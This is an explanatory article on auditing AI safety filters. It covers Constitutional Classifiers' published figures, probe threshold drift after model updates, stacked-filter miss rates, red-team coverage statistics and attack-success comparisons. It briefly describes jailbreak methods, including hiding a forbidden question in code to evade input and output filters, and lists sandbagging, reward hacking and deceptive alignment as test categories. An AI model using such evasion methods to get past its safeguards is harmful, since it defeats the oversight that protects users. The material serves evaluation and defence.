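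Even a perfect format checker would show this decline, because it cannot tell a success from a boxed wrong answer. AUROC gives it half credit for each pair of these, so if a share r of failures are boxed, its AUROC is 1 − r/2, which falls from 0.92 to 0.52 here. For a checker that flags 99% of unboxed answers and no boxed ones, t falls even more, from 83% of all failures caught before training to 4% afterwards.

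A team that trusts the lower figure may retrain a good checker and damage it. Cieślak and Łubiński showed this with programs that process heart recordings and must fit within a device's time and memory limits. The original checker detected violations of those limits with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. When they retrained it on the improved models' outputs, labelled only by overall success, the AUROC fell to about 0.9 for neural-network checkers and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for checkers based on decision trees.

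Retraining did no damage when they labelled the outputs for the limits themselves and added older outputs, including some that broke those limits. An auditor should likewise test each checker on violations of the requirement it covers, and may have to take them from earlier versions of the model if the new one rarely produces any. The experiments used small, specialised checkers and did not retrain a large AI judge, so retraining may not damage a large judge in the same way. But the arithmetic behind the falling AUROC applies to any checker that covers only one of several requirements.

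## Can an audit accept a safety filter's published error rates?

An auditor can rarely use a safety filter's published error rates unchanged, because each rate applies to one version of the filter, one threshold and one set of inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers filters, but an outside auditor still cannot use them as the value of t, the share of harmful material that the filter catches, for another deployment.

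*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first design. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier screens what users send, another screens Claude's answer as it appears, and either can block the exchange. The design is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

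### Several systems under one name

Anthropic's figures come from at least three different systems:

| Published figure | System | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| About 44% of traffic refused | Prototype | Claude.ai traffic |
| No universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours | Prototype | Attacks by 183 active participants |
| 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Chemical-weapons version | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
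| 4.4% of attacks succeeded | Chemical-weapons version | 10,000 synthetic attacks |
| 0.05% of queries flagged | 2026 version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 |
| No universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours | 2026 version | About 198,000 attempts by paid red teamers |

In the 2025 paper, the prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The version with only 0.38% extra refusals faced only automated attacks in that paper. The summary gives the two figures close together, so a hurried reader could think they describe the same filter. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company then let the public attack a chemical-weapons demo for a week. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

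The refusal rate on real traffic is the easiest of these figures to use. The flag rate q includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so when harmful requests are rare, f cannot be noticeably higher than q. An auditor can therefore conclude that the 2026 version's f was at most about 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic that December.

The rate can differ on other traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry tutoring service should expect a higher f. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. An auditor who assumed an f of 0.1% and saw a flag rate of 0.05% would calculate a negative share of harmful requests.

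Cunningham and colleagues present the 0.05% as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%, but the units also differ, since the new figure is a share of queries and the old one comes from a sample of conversations. If the old figure counts every conversation with at least one extra refusal, and a typical conversation has eight queries, 0.05% of queries would correspond to about 0.4% of conversations. The old figure is also only about 19 conversations in 5,000, an increase that Anthropic found was not statistically significant. It is fairer to compare the 0.05% with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

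The guarded model resisted over 95% of the synthetic attacks, while Claude alone resisted only 14%. The attacks all targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers built them by combining a fixed set of techniques. They also chose the filter's thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. The 95% is therefore evidence that the filter handles attacks of those kinds, but it is not an estimate of t for another topic or for people who adapt their attacks to the filter. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of test cases.

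An auditor cannot calculate t from hours of red teaming, because hours measure effort. The number of hours is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it by counting the time slots in which each participant used the system, then calibrating the total against participants' own reports of their hours. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

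How much an hour of attack reveals also depends on who is attacking. Red teamers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions past a two-stage version of the filter. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Counts of successful attacks are more informative, but they are small. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on their final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average and, if vulnerabilities occur independently, one or none about 12% of the time. The new system may well be stronger, but this comparison alone is weak evidence of that, especially since the questions and rewards also changed.

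### How a filter's threshold goes out of date

Some filters are probes, which are small classifiers that use the guarded model's internal activations as input. The 2026 Constitutional Classifier uses a probe as its first stage because it takes almost no compute to run. Since a probe's input comes from the model, a model update can change the probe's error rates even if nobody changes the probe.

The AUROC, the usual measure of ranking quality, may not reveal this. Suppose a probe's scores for benign prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve with a mean of 2. A threshold of 2.33 gives an f of 1% and a t of 37%. If an update adds 1.3 to every score and the threshold stays the same, f rises to 15% and t to 83%, but the AUROC stays at 0.92 because the prompts keep the same order.

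Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost exactly this pattern in real models. They trained probes on open models, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. Their November 2026 study has 18 test cells, each pairing an update with a dataset, and covers 16 public updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The two most extreme cells were:

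| Update | f before | f after | t before | t after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 1.01% | 15.12% | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | About 1% | About 0.06% | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

Either change could reverse an audit's verdict. Suppose 8% of a chatbot's incoming prompts are harmful and the tolerance is 5%. The auditor corrects the probe's flag rate with the error rates from before the update. After the second update, the probe flags 3.0% of prompts and the auditor estimates that 2.7% are harmful, so the audit gives a wrong pass. If the tolerance were 10%, the first update would cause a wrong fail, because the probe would flag 20% of prompts and the auditor would estimate that 50% are harmful.

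Eight of the ten increases occurred in the first phase of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the second phase, which mainly covered updates from one chat model to another and steps in chat models' training, f doubled in two of nine cells. Developers of deployed chatbots are more likely to make the kinds of updates covered in the second phase, so large increases may be less common in practice than in the study as a whole. However, the two phases also differed in how the models received the prompts, and Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

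### Re-setting the threshold

A developer can return f to its target without new labels by running a stored set of benign prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until 1% of them score above it. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each of the nine first-phase cells, f came back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

This procedure uses no harmful prompts, so it can't show how many of them the filter now misses. Even a filter that assigned scores at random would have an f of 1% after the repair, but its t would also be 1%. In the Mistral base-model example, the repair brought f back to 1% but left t at 35%, below the 40% from before the update. On a second dataset, t went from 71% before the update to 63% after the repair. In the other first-phase cells, t ended close to its old value or above it. An auditor needs labelled harmful prompts to find out whether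 t has fallen.

The repaired f applies only to benign prompts like the stored ones. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, with the threshold unchanged, f rose by only 17% on the main test set. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones, the same probe flagged more than twice as many safe prompts as before. This is another example of the spectrum effect. An auditor who checked only the main test set would have missed the change.

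Counting flags on stored benign prompts is still a much better check than measuring the AUROC. Shire and Kim compared the two on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. A rule based on falls in the AUROC detected 1.9% of the cases in which f had doubled or halved. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold detected 93.6% of these cases and correctly raised no alarm in 88.6% of the others.

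### Monitoring without labels

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out that privacy rules and contracts can prevent people from reading production traffic. An auditor then has no labelled cases from the deployment and has to look for indirect signs that the error rates have changed.

One such sign is a change in the filter's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) introduces a monitor that compares a filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with its earlier scores on harmless prompts. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised no alarm before the change or on a parallel stream with no change. The monitor met this standard in 694 of 800 test cells (86.8%). False-alarm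 rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the four filters.

These tests were easier than real monitoring, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and replaced the harmless ones all at once. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only if it affected at least 20% of the prompts. Leong tested only one filter on a more varied mixture of harmless traffic, and false alarms became 5.4 times as common. Calibrating the monitor on representative traffic can reduce these false alarms.

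A more basic limitation is that the monitor responds to changes in a filter's scores, not to changes in its accuracy. Leong also tested it on 22 attacks that had fooled one of the filters. That filter gave most of them the low scores it gives harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The set of attacks is small, but the problem is general, because a monitor that uses only scores cannot distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one that scores the same. An alarm is therefore a good reason to stop relying on the published rates, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that they still apply.

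Faulkner and colleagues instead had a second model read each input and predict whether the filter's decision was correct. They tested this on three open filters and 13 datasets. On average, the filters missed between 46% and 59% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged between 6% and 10% of harmless ones. A predictor that always assumed the filter was right would have been correct for 58% to 69% of decisions, depending on the filter. The best predictors were correct for 79% to 84%.

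But the improvement was uneven. For one filter, Qwen3Guard, the predictor with the highest average accuracy beat that simple assumption on only six of the 13 datasets. When privacy rules also meant that the second model received only a coded fingerprint of each input instead of the text, accuracy improved by at most about three percentage points. An auditor who uses such a predictor also needs its error rates on the new traffic, and would again have to take them from labelled data collected elsewhere.

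### Filters in other languages

A filter's list of supported languages gives little information about its local error rates. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested filters on 665 prompts from Taiwan, a fifth of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught 56.4% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. About 69% of the harmful prompts it missed used a style of rhetorical question common in Taiwanese internet slang, in which the writer presents an insult or a harmful request as casual gossip.

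Llama Guard's documentation does not list Mandarin as a supported language, so an auditor might have expected it to perform poorly in Mandarin. Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, yet in its strict mode it wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts. Eighteen of the 21 errors involved politics, including a request to write a neutral speech as Taiwan's president. Such topics are sensitive in some Mandarin-speaking places but ordinary in Taiwan, so the filter's f depends on whose standard the audit applies as well as on the language.

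Local data can help a great deal. Chu and colleagues raised t to 94.0% and cut f to 0.2% by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 prompts from Taiwan. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on a different Taiwanese service. A score monitor might be slow to warn of language problems. In Leong's tests, detection was slowest for Llama Guard on Singlish, a Singaporean mixture of English and other languages, taking 94 prompts on average.

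### Multiplying the miss rates of stacked filters

Developers often use several filters together. Sharma and colleagues compare theirs to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful inputs will together miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second filter catches the same share of the harmful inputs that got past the first as it does of all harmful inputs.

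Suppose instead that 5% of harmful inputs defeat both filters, perhaps because they use a code that neither can interpret. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining inputs. If those misses are independent, the two filters together miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

Out of 10,000 harmful inputs, about 530 get through instead of 100. A third filter with the same weakness would reduce the share that gets through only to about 5.0%, while multiplying the error rates would give 0.1%.

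If the filters' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the share of inputs that both miss is m₁m₂ + c, where c is the covariance of their misses. An auditor cannot calculate c from the separate published miss rates. If each filter misses 10% of inputs, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero, if they never miss the same input, to 10%, if they miss exactly the same ones.

There are good reasons to expect c to be positive. Some inputs are harder than others. In the earlier example of two stacked filters, each filter misses 13% of an 80/20 mix of blatant and subtle violations. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both filters would miss 1.7% of violations, but both miss 4.25%, even though their misses are independent within each type. Attackers also look for inputs that get past every filter at once. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking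 computer code to get past the input filter, then tell the model to disguise its answer to get past the output filter.

An auditor can combine the error rates of two filters without assuming the filters are independent, as results from Sharma and colleagues show. On a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, 14% of attacks succeeded against Claude without filters, 2% with the input filter, and 0.5% with both filters. The input filter let through about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output filter let through one in four of those that remained. Multiplying these two rates is valid because the second describes only attacks that had already passed the first filter. An auditor can also measure the combined rate directly by running the whole stack on the same labelled harmful inputs and counting how many get through.

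Using different kinds of filter can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. The lower correlation is a good reason to choose that design, but it does not justify multiplying the miss rates.

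Multiplying miss rates is also wrong for a cascade of filters, where a first stage that uses little compute checks everything and a second stage checks only what the first one flags. A harmful input gets through if either stage misses it, so two stages that each miss 10% miss between 10% and 20% together, and 19% if their misses are independent. The 2026 Constitutional Classifier is a cascade of this general kind, although its second stage also uses the score from the first stage, a probe. Its developers limit first-stage misses by setting a low threshold, so the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage even though the whole system flags only 0.05%.

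## What does a red-team coverage figure from elsewhere establish?

A coverage figure from another red team shows how far that team searched, but it rarely supports an upper limit on how often the system will fail in use. "Coverage" can mean the share of listed threat categories the team reached, the effort it spent, or the probability that one more attempt would reveal nothing new. An auditor can use only the last of these to calculate risk, and only if future cases arise in the same way the team's did.

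### Share of a list of threats

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for failures automatically and scores its own coverage of six categories: reward hacking, deceptive alignment, data exfiltration, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), inappropriate tool use and chain-of-thought manipulation. Coverage is the share of these categories in which at least one response scores above a threshold on the system's own failure detector. The paper reports full coverage for a search of the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

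The 100% figure depends on which categories the list includes. The list omits help with making weapons, so a model that gave such help freely could get the same score. Adding six untested categories would halve the figure without any change in the testing. The score also rises when the detector finds failures, so a model with no failures in any category would score 0% however thoroughly the team searched it. An auditor would therefore be wrong to read 100% as a sign of safety.

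Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that lists of harms have systematic gaps because people list the harms they know. Cryptographers once judged banks' systems by their mathematics. Ross Anderson surveyed cash-machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. A more thorough search for mathematical weaknesses would not have found those problems.

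Gaikwad also gave the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and five other languages. A version of Llama Guard 3 labelled none of the 75 English responses unsafe, but it flagged 35 of the 375 responses in other languages (9.3%). A team with an English-only list could have covered the whole list and reported no failures. But this evidence is weak, because a program translated the requests and no native speakers checked the labels. If Llama Guard wrongly flags about 9% of harmless responses in those languages, all 375 responses may have been safe.

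### Effort spent

Anthropic's estimates of red-team hours for its Constitutional Classifiers are another kind of coverage figure, one that measures effort. Effort is more informative when the team also records when each success came. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) object in *Helpful to a Fault* that a success rate alone doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. They gave an automated attacker up to ten strategies for each harmful task and plotted the share of tasks it had succeeded on after one strategy, after two, and so on. Adding up the ten shares gives a single score, which is higher when successes come early.

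Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds on 60% of tasks against each of two agents. Against the first agent, the first strategy produces every success, and the score is 10 × 0.6, or 6.0. Against the second, each of ten strategies succeeds on another 6% of the tasks, and the score is 3.3. The attack success rates are equal, but the second agent takes much more work to break.

The result is still specific to one attacker. Talokar and colleagues' attacker, allowed five strategies per task, scored about 68 out of 100 against an agent based on Qwen3-Next, on a measure of how much of the harmful task the agent carried out. An older automated attacker, designed for chatbots, scored 27 with the same number of strategies. An auditor who knew only that a team had tried five strategies per task could not tell which score to expect.

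### The chance that the next case is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next case shows a kind of failure not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is s/n, where n is the number of cases and s is the number of kinds of failure that occurred exactly once. If ten kinds of failure occur exactly once in 400 sessions, the estimated missing mass is 10/400, or 2.5%.

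Singletons matter because each is a kind of failure that appeared in one session and in none of the other 399. Ten of the 400 sessions contained a singleton, so 2.5% of the sessions would have surprised a team that had seen all the others.

The algebra gives the same result. A kind of failure with probability p appears exactly once in n sessions with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

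Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The estimate's average value equals the average missing mass after n − 1 sessions. After n sessions, the average missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

The missing mass is the failure rate that would remain if the developer fixed every kind of failure already seen and caused no new ones. The failure rate θ also includes the kinds already seen. Suppose the 400 sessions contain a further 30 failures, of kinds that occurred more than once. The observed failure rate is then 40 in 400, or 10%, while the estimated missing mass is still 2.5%. An auditor who compared the 2.5% with a 5% tolerance before any fixes would pass a system that fails twice as often as the standard allows.

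The estimate also depends on how the team sorts failures into kinds. If the team groups the ten singletons into two broad kinds with five cases each, no singletons remain and the estimate falls to zero, although the sessions are the same. The team must also record repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that public bug archives usually hold one report per defect, however many users met it. A red-team report that lists each finding once also leaves out repeats, so an auditor who wants to estimate the missing mass needs the full log of sessions.

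### An upper bound only on average

In the same paper, from July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n a "conservative upper bound" on the probability that a user meets an undiscovered defect. They tested it on a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs, where each draw represents one user meeting one bug:

| Draws | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate covered the true value |
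|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The average estimate is above the average true value in every row, which is what the paper means by "conservative". But with 50 draws, the estimate was too low in 43% of samples, whereas a 95% confidence limit would be too low in at most 5%. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is noisy and suggests adding a margin for sampling error.

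That margin can be much larger than the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass. For 400 sessions and a γ of 5%, the margin is 25.6 percentage points. The red team with ten singletons can therefore say only that its missing mass is below about 28%. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take roughly 41,000 sessions.

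A newer method gives tighter confidence limits and lets the developer check them after every session. Ordinary limits don't allow this, because a developer who keeps checking until the limit looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

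In a simple version, the developer wants to show that the missing mass is below 5% and starts with $1. A session with no new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and a session with a new kind multiplies it by 0.05. If the missing mass is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 1, so the bet is fair. If the missing mass is higher, the developer loses money on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20 while the missing mass stays at 5% or more. The developer can therefore stop testing at $20, which takes 62 sessions if none of them finds a new kind of failure. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that a burst of early discoveries does not wipe out the developer's money.

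Li and colleagues tested this method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Certifying that the missing mass was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. It would take fewer for a system with fewer kinds of failure, but a red team that ran a few hundred sessions on a system like this could not have certified even that loose limit.

### Whose next case?

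The missing mass describes the next case from the process that produced the earlier ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzers, programs that test other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs, to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. A bug that the fuzzer almost never triggers may affect users every day. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the claim about security to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and whose tools are no more efficient.

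A red team's coverage figure doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed if they adapt. Suppose a weakness has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up in a red team's session. If the team misses it, the weakness adds only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass. Once an attacker finds it and tells others, half of the following week's attacks might exploit it. The team's estimate was right for its own next session but gave no information about that week's attacks.

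Red teams adapt too, because they follow up on whatever looks promising. Their sessions are therefore not independent draws, though this may do less damage to the estimates. Böhme tested the estimates on a fuzzer that builds on its own earlier finds, and they became more accurate as it generated more inputs. However, researchers rarely know the true value for a large program. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) therefore planned to generate artificial programs in which the total amount of code a fuzzer can reach is known, and to compare estimates with that total.

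For ordinary users, an auditor can get much closer to the right process. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. The resulting estimates predicted rates of misbehaviour after release better than those from conversations chosen for being adversarial. Li and colleagues can also adjust their limit when the test cases differ from real use, if the tester knows how much more or less likely each case was in the test than in real use. A developer who designs the test can know this, but an auditor with another team's coverage figure usually can't, and nobody knows it for future attackers.

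### When the red team finds nothing

A test that finds no failures also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is θ, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when θ is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 cases with no failures, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The Good–Turing estimate for the same cases is zero because a test with no failures has no singletons, which is another reason not to treat that estimate as an upper limit.

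For example, the 75 clean responses in Gaikwad's English results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4%. For the 50 requests in one of the two subsets, 3/n gives an upper bound of 6%, while Gaikwad reports 7.1% from a somewhat more cautious two-sided interval.

A limit of 0.3% sounds reassuring, but it allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean cases. Even at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is

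1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an AI judge checks the cases and catches only 75% of failures, correcting for its misses raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 4/n. The limit also holds only if the cases resemble those in use, so 1,000 failed attacks by a weak team put no limit on the success rate of a stronger one.

### Forecasts of rare behaviours

Developers can't run billions of tests, so some researchers forecast rare failures from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's probability of producing a bad response. This gives more information than a single test, in which a query that fails once in 1,000 tries will almost certainly look safe, because the probability shows how close the model is to failing. The paper then fits a straight line, on a transformed scale, to the ten queries with the highest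 probabilities. The line shows how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, and the paper extends it to the number expected in deployment.

One study used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for behaviour the test may never have shown directly, but it is a wide margin for an audit. If the forecast is 1% and the tolerance is 5%, the forecast would count as accurate even if the true value were 10%, twice the tolerance, or as low as 0.1%. Such a forecast is more useful for deciding which behaviours need more testing than for deciding whether a system passes.

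Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries and that attackers do not adapt. Even when the distribution is the same, a small test can miss a rare type of input. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chatbot that is likely to fail on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred.

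Schwarzer and Niekum prove that omitting a type of input from the test biases the forecast downwards. The forecast line describes only the inputs in the test, and the riskiest inputs lie above it. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts, so a test set of 44 would contain none of them about 87% of the time. They also used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. Random noise in the standard method tends to push forecasts up, so it probably doesn't explain the eleven low results. A better forecasting formula might not help, because the common inputs may carry little information about the rare ones.

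Forecasts and estimates for one model are a poor guide to another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. The probabilities varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

An auditor may want to use another team's attack success rate as a benchmark, for example to argue that a new system is safer than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such comparisons. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first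 condition, even if the researchers counted the survivors accurately.

They found the same mistake in a study of attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For its own method, the study generated 392 responses to each harmful question and judged the most promising one. For the rival, it generated one response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is

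1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The difference in counting could therefore explain the whole gap. To show how much repetition matters, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 questions from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack. With 50 responses per question, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The original study reported 31% with one response per question, although it used a somewhat different judge.

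An auditor can't convert a single-try success rate into a best-of-many rate without the results for each question. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every question succeeds 1% of the time, in which case nearly all of them succeed at least once in 392 tries. It could also mean that 1% of the questions always succeed and the rest never do, in which case the best-of-392 rate is still 1%.

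The questions themselves can make a measurement invalid. In the set of 160, the original study found the highest success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, in a category on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the category's ten questions and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The high success rate there mostly shows that the models answered questions they were arguably free to answer.

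The judge's errors also affect the reported success rate. In one of their examples, attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But its true and false positive rates differ between the systems, so the reported success rates are 46% and 60%.

Publication adds a further bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns against treating either academic attack papers or providers' safety reports as an unbiased census. It asks that every claim include the date of access, the model version, the settings for generating responses, any visible safety layers, and whether the result held after the provider updated the system. To compare figures, the auditor also needs the number of tries per question and the rule for counting a success.

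### False successes when real ones are rare

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly inflate a low attack success rate. By Bayes' rule, the judge's precision, which here is the share of reported successes that are real, is

tθ / (tθ + f(1 − θ))

where θ is the true attack success rate. When θ is small, the false alarms in the denominator outnumber the real successes.

In Wan and colleagues' test of evaluators, Llama Guard 3 labeled about 94% of successful attacks and about 2% of failed ones as successful. Using its labels would have given an attack success rate of 6.3% on that test instead of the true 4.6%. Suppose it has the same error rates on a better-defended system, where 50 of 10,000 attacks succeed. It would then label about 47 real successes and 201 failed attacks as successful, giving a rate of 2.5% instead of 0.5%. About four out of five of the counted successes would be false.

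This can also hide real progress. If the developer cuts the number of successful attacks from 50 to 5, the reported rate falls only from 2.5% to 2.1%, so an auditor comparing the two versions would see a small improvement.

Best-of-many counting makes the problem much worse, because each response is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a model never produces a forbidden output and the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as successes. If the false alarms are independent and one flagged response is enough, a team that collects 392 responses per question will report success on 98% of the questions. People can remove most of these false successes by reading every response the judge flagged. For the 10,000 attacks above, they would have to read about 248 responses, and they would still not find the three successes that the judge missed.

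## How can an audit measure the error rates itself, and what does that cost?

An auditor can estimate the error rates t and f without external figures by having people label a random sample of the audited system's outputs. An AI judge can reduce the number of human labels needed, but only if it is accurate enough, and the auditor needs some human labels to check its accuracy.

### Human labels alone

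The chatbot from the earlier example fails on 8% of its outputs, and the tolerance is 5%. If reviewers read 300 random outputs, they will find about 24 failures. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 12%, so the chatbot does not pass. To keep the risk of a wrong pass below 5%, the auditor can allow at most 8 failures in 300, and this chatbot would have that few in about one of every 10,000 audits. When the audit used borrowed error rates and 10,000 judged outputs, the same chatbot passed almost every time.

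Feng and colleagues call this direct hypothesis testing. It uses neither t nor f, and it assumes only that the sample is random and that the reviewers recognise failures. Its weakness is low statistical power. A chatbot with a 2% failure rate would pass this audit 85% of the time, but one with a 3% failure rate would pass only 45% of the time. Raising the second chatbot's chance of passing to 80% would take about 630 labels.

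### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng and colleagues designed their test to get more power from the same labels by adding a large number of judge verdicts:

1. Reviewers label a small random sample, and the judge grades the same outputs. The auditor counts t and f.
2. The auditor converts the tolerance α into a flag rate, α′ = f + (t − f)α.
3. The auditor lowers that pass mark to allow for sampling error in the judge's flag rate, in t and in f.
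4. The judge grades a large second sample, and the system passes if its flag rate is below the lowered mark.

For a 5% risk of a wrong pass, the lowered mark is

α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ]

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge grades, m₁ is the number of labelled failures and m₀ is the number of labelled acceptable outputs. The weights α and 1 − α are the ones that t and f carry in the pass mark.

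Suppose the 300 labels on the example chatbot include 24 failures, of which the judge flags 17, and 276 acceptable outputs, of which it flags 6. Then t is 71%, f is 2.2% and α′ is 5.6%. If the judge reviews 10,000 further outputs, the lowered mark is 4.0%. The judge flags 7.44% of them, which is above the mark, so the chatbot fails, as it should. Over 70% of the variance under the square root comes from the estimate of f and about 5% from the 10,000 verdicts, so another million verdicts would hardly raise the mark.

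The paper's theorem allows the risk of a wrong pass to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as m₁, m₀ and n grow, which is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee described in the abstract. When failures are rare, m₁ can be very small even in a reasonably large sample, and the paper acknowledges that its approximation may then be less accurate.

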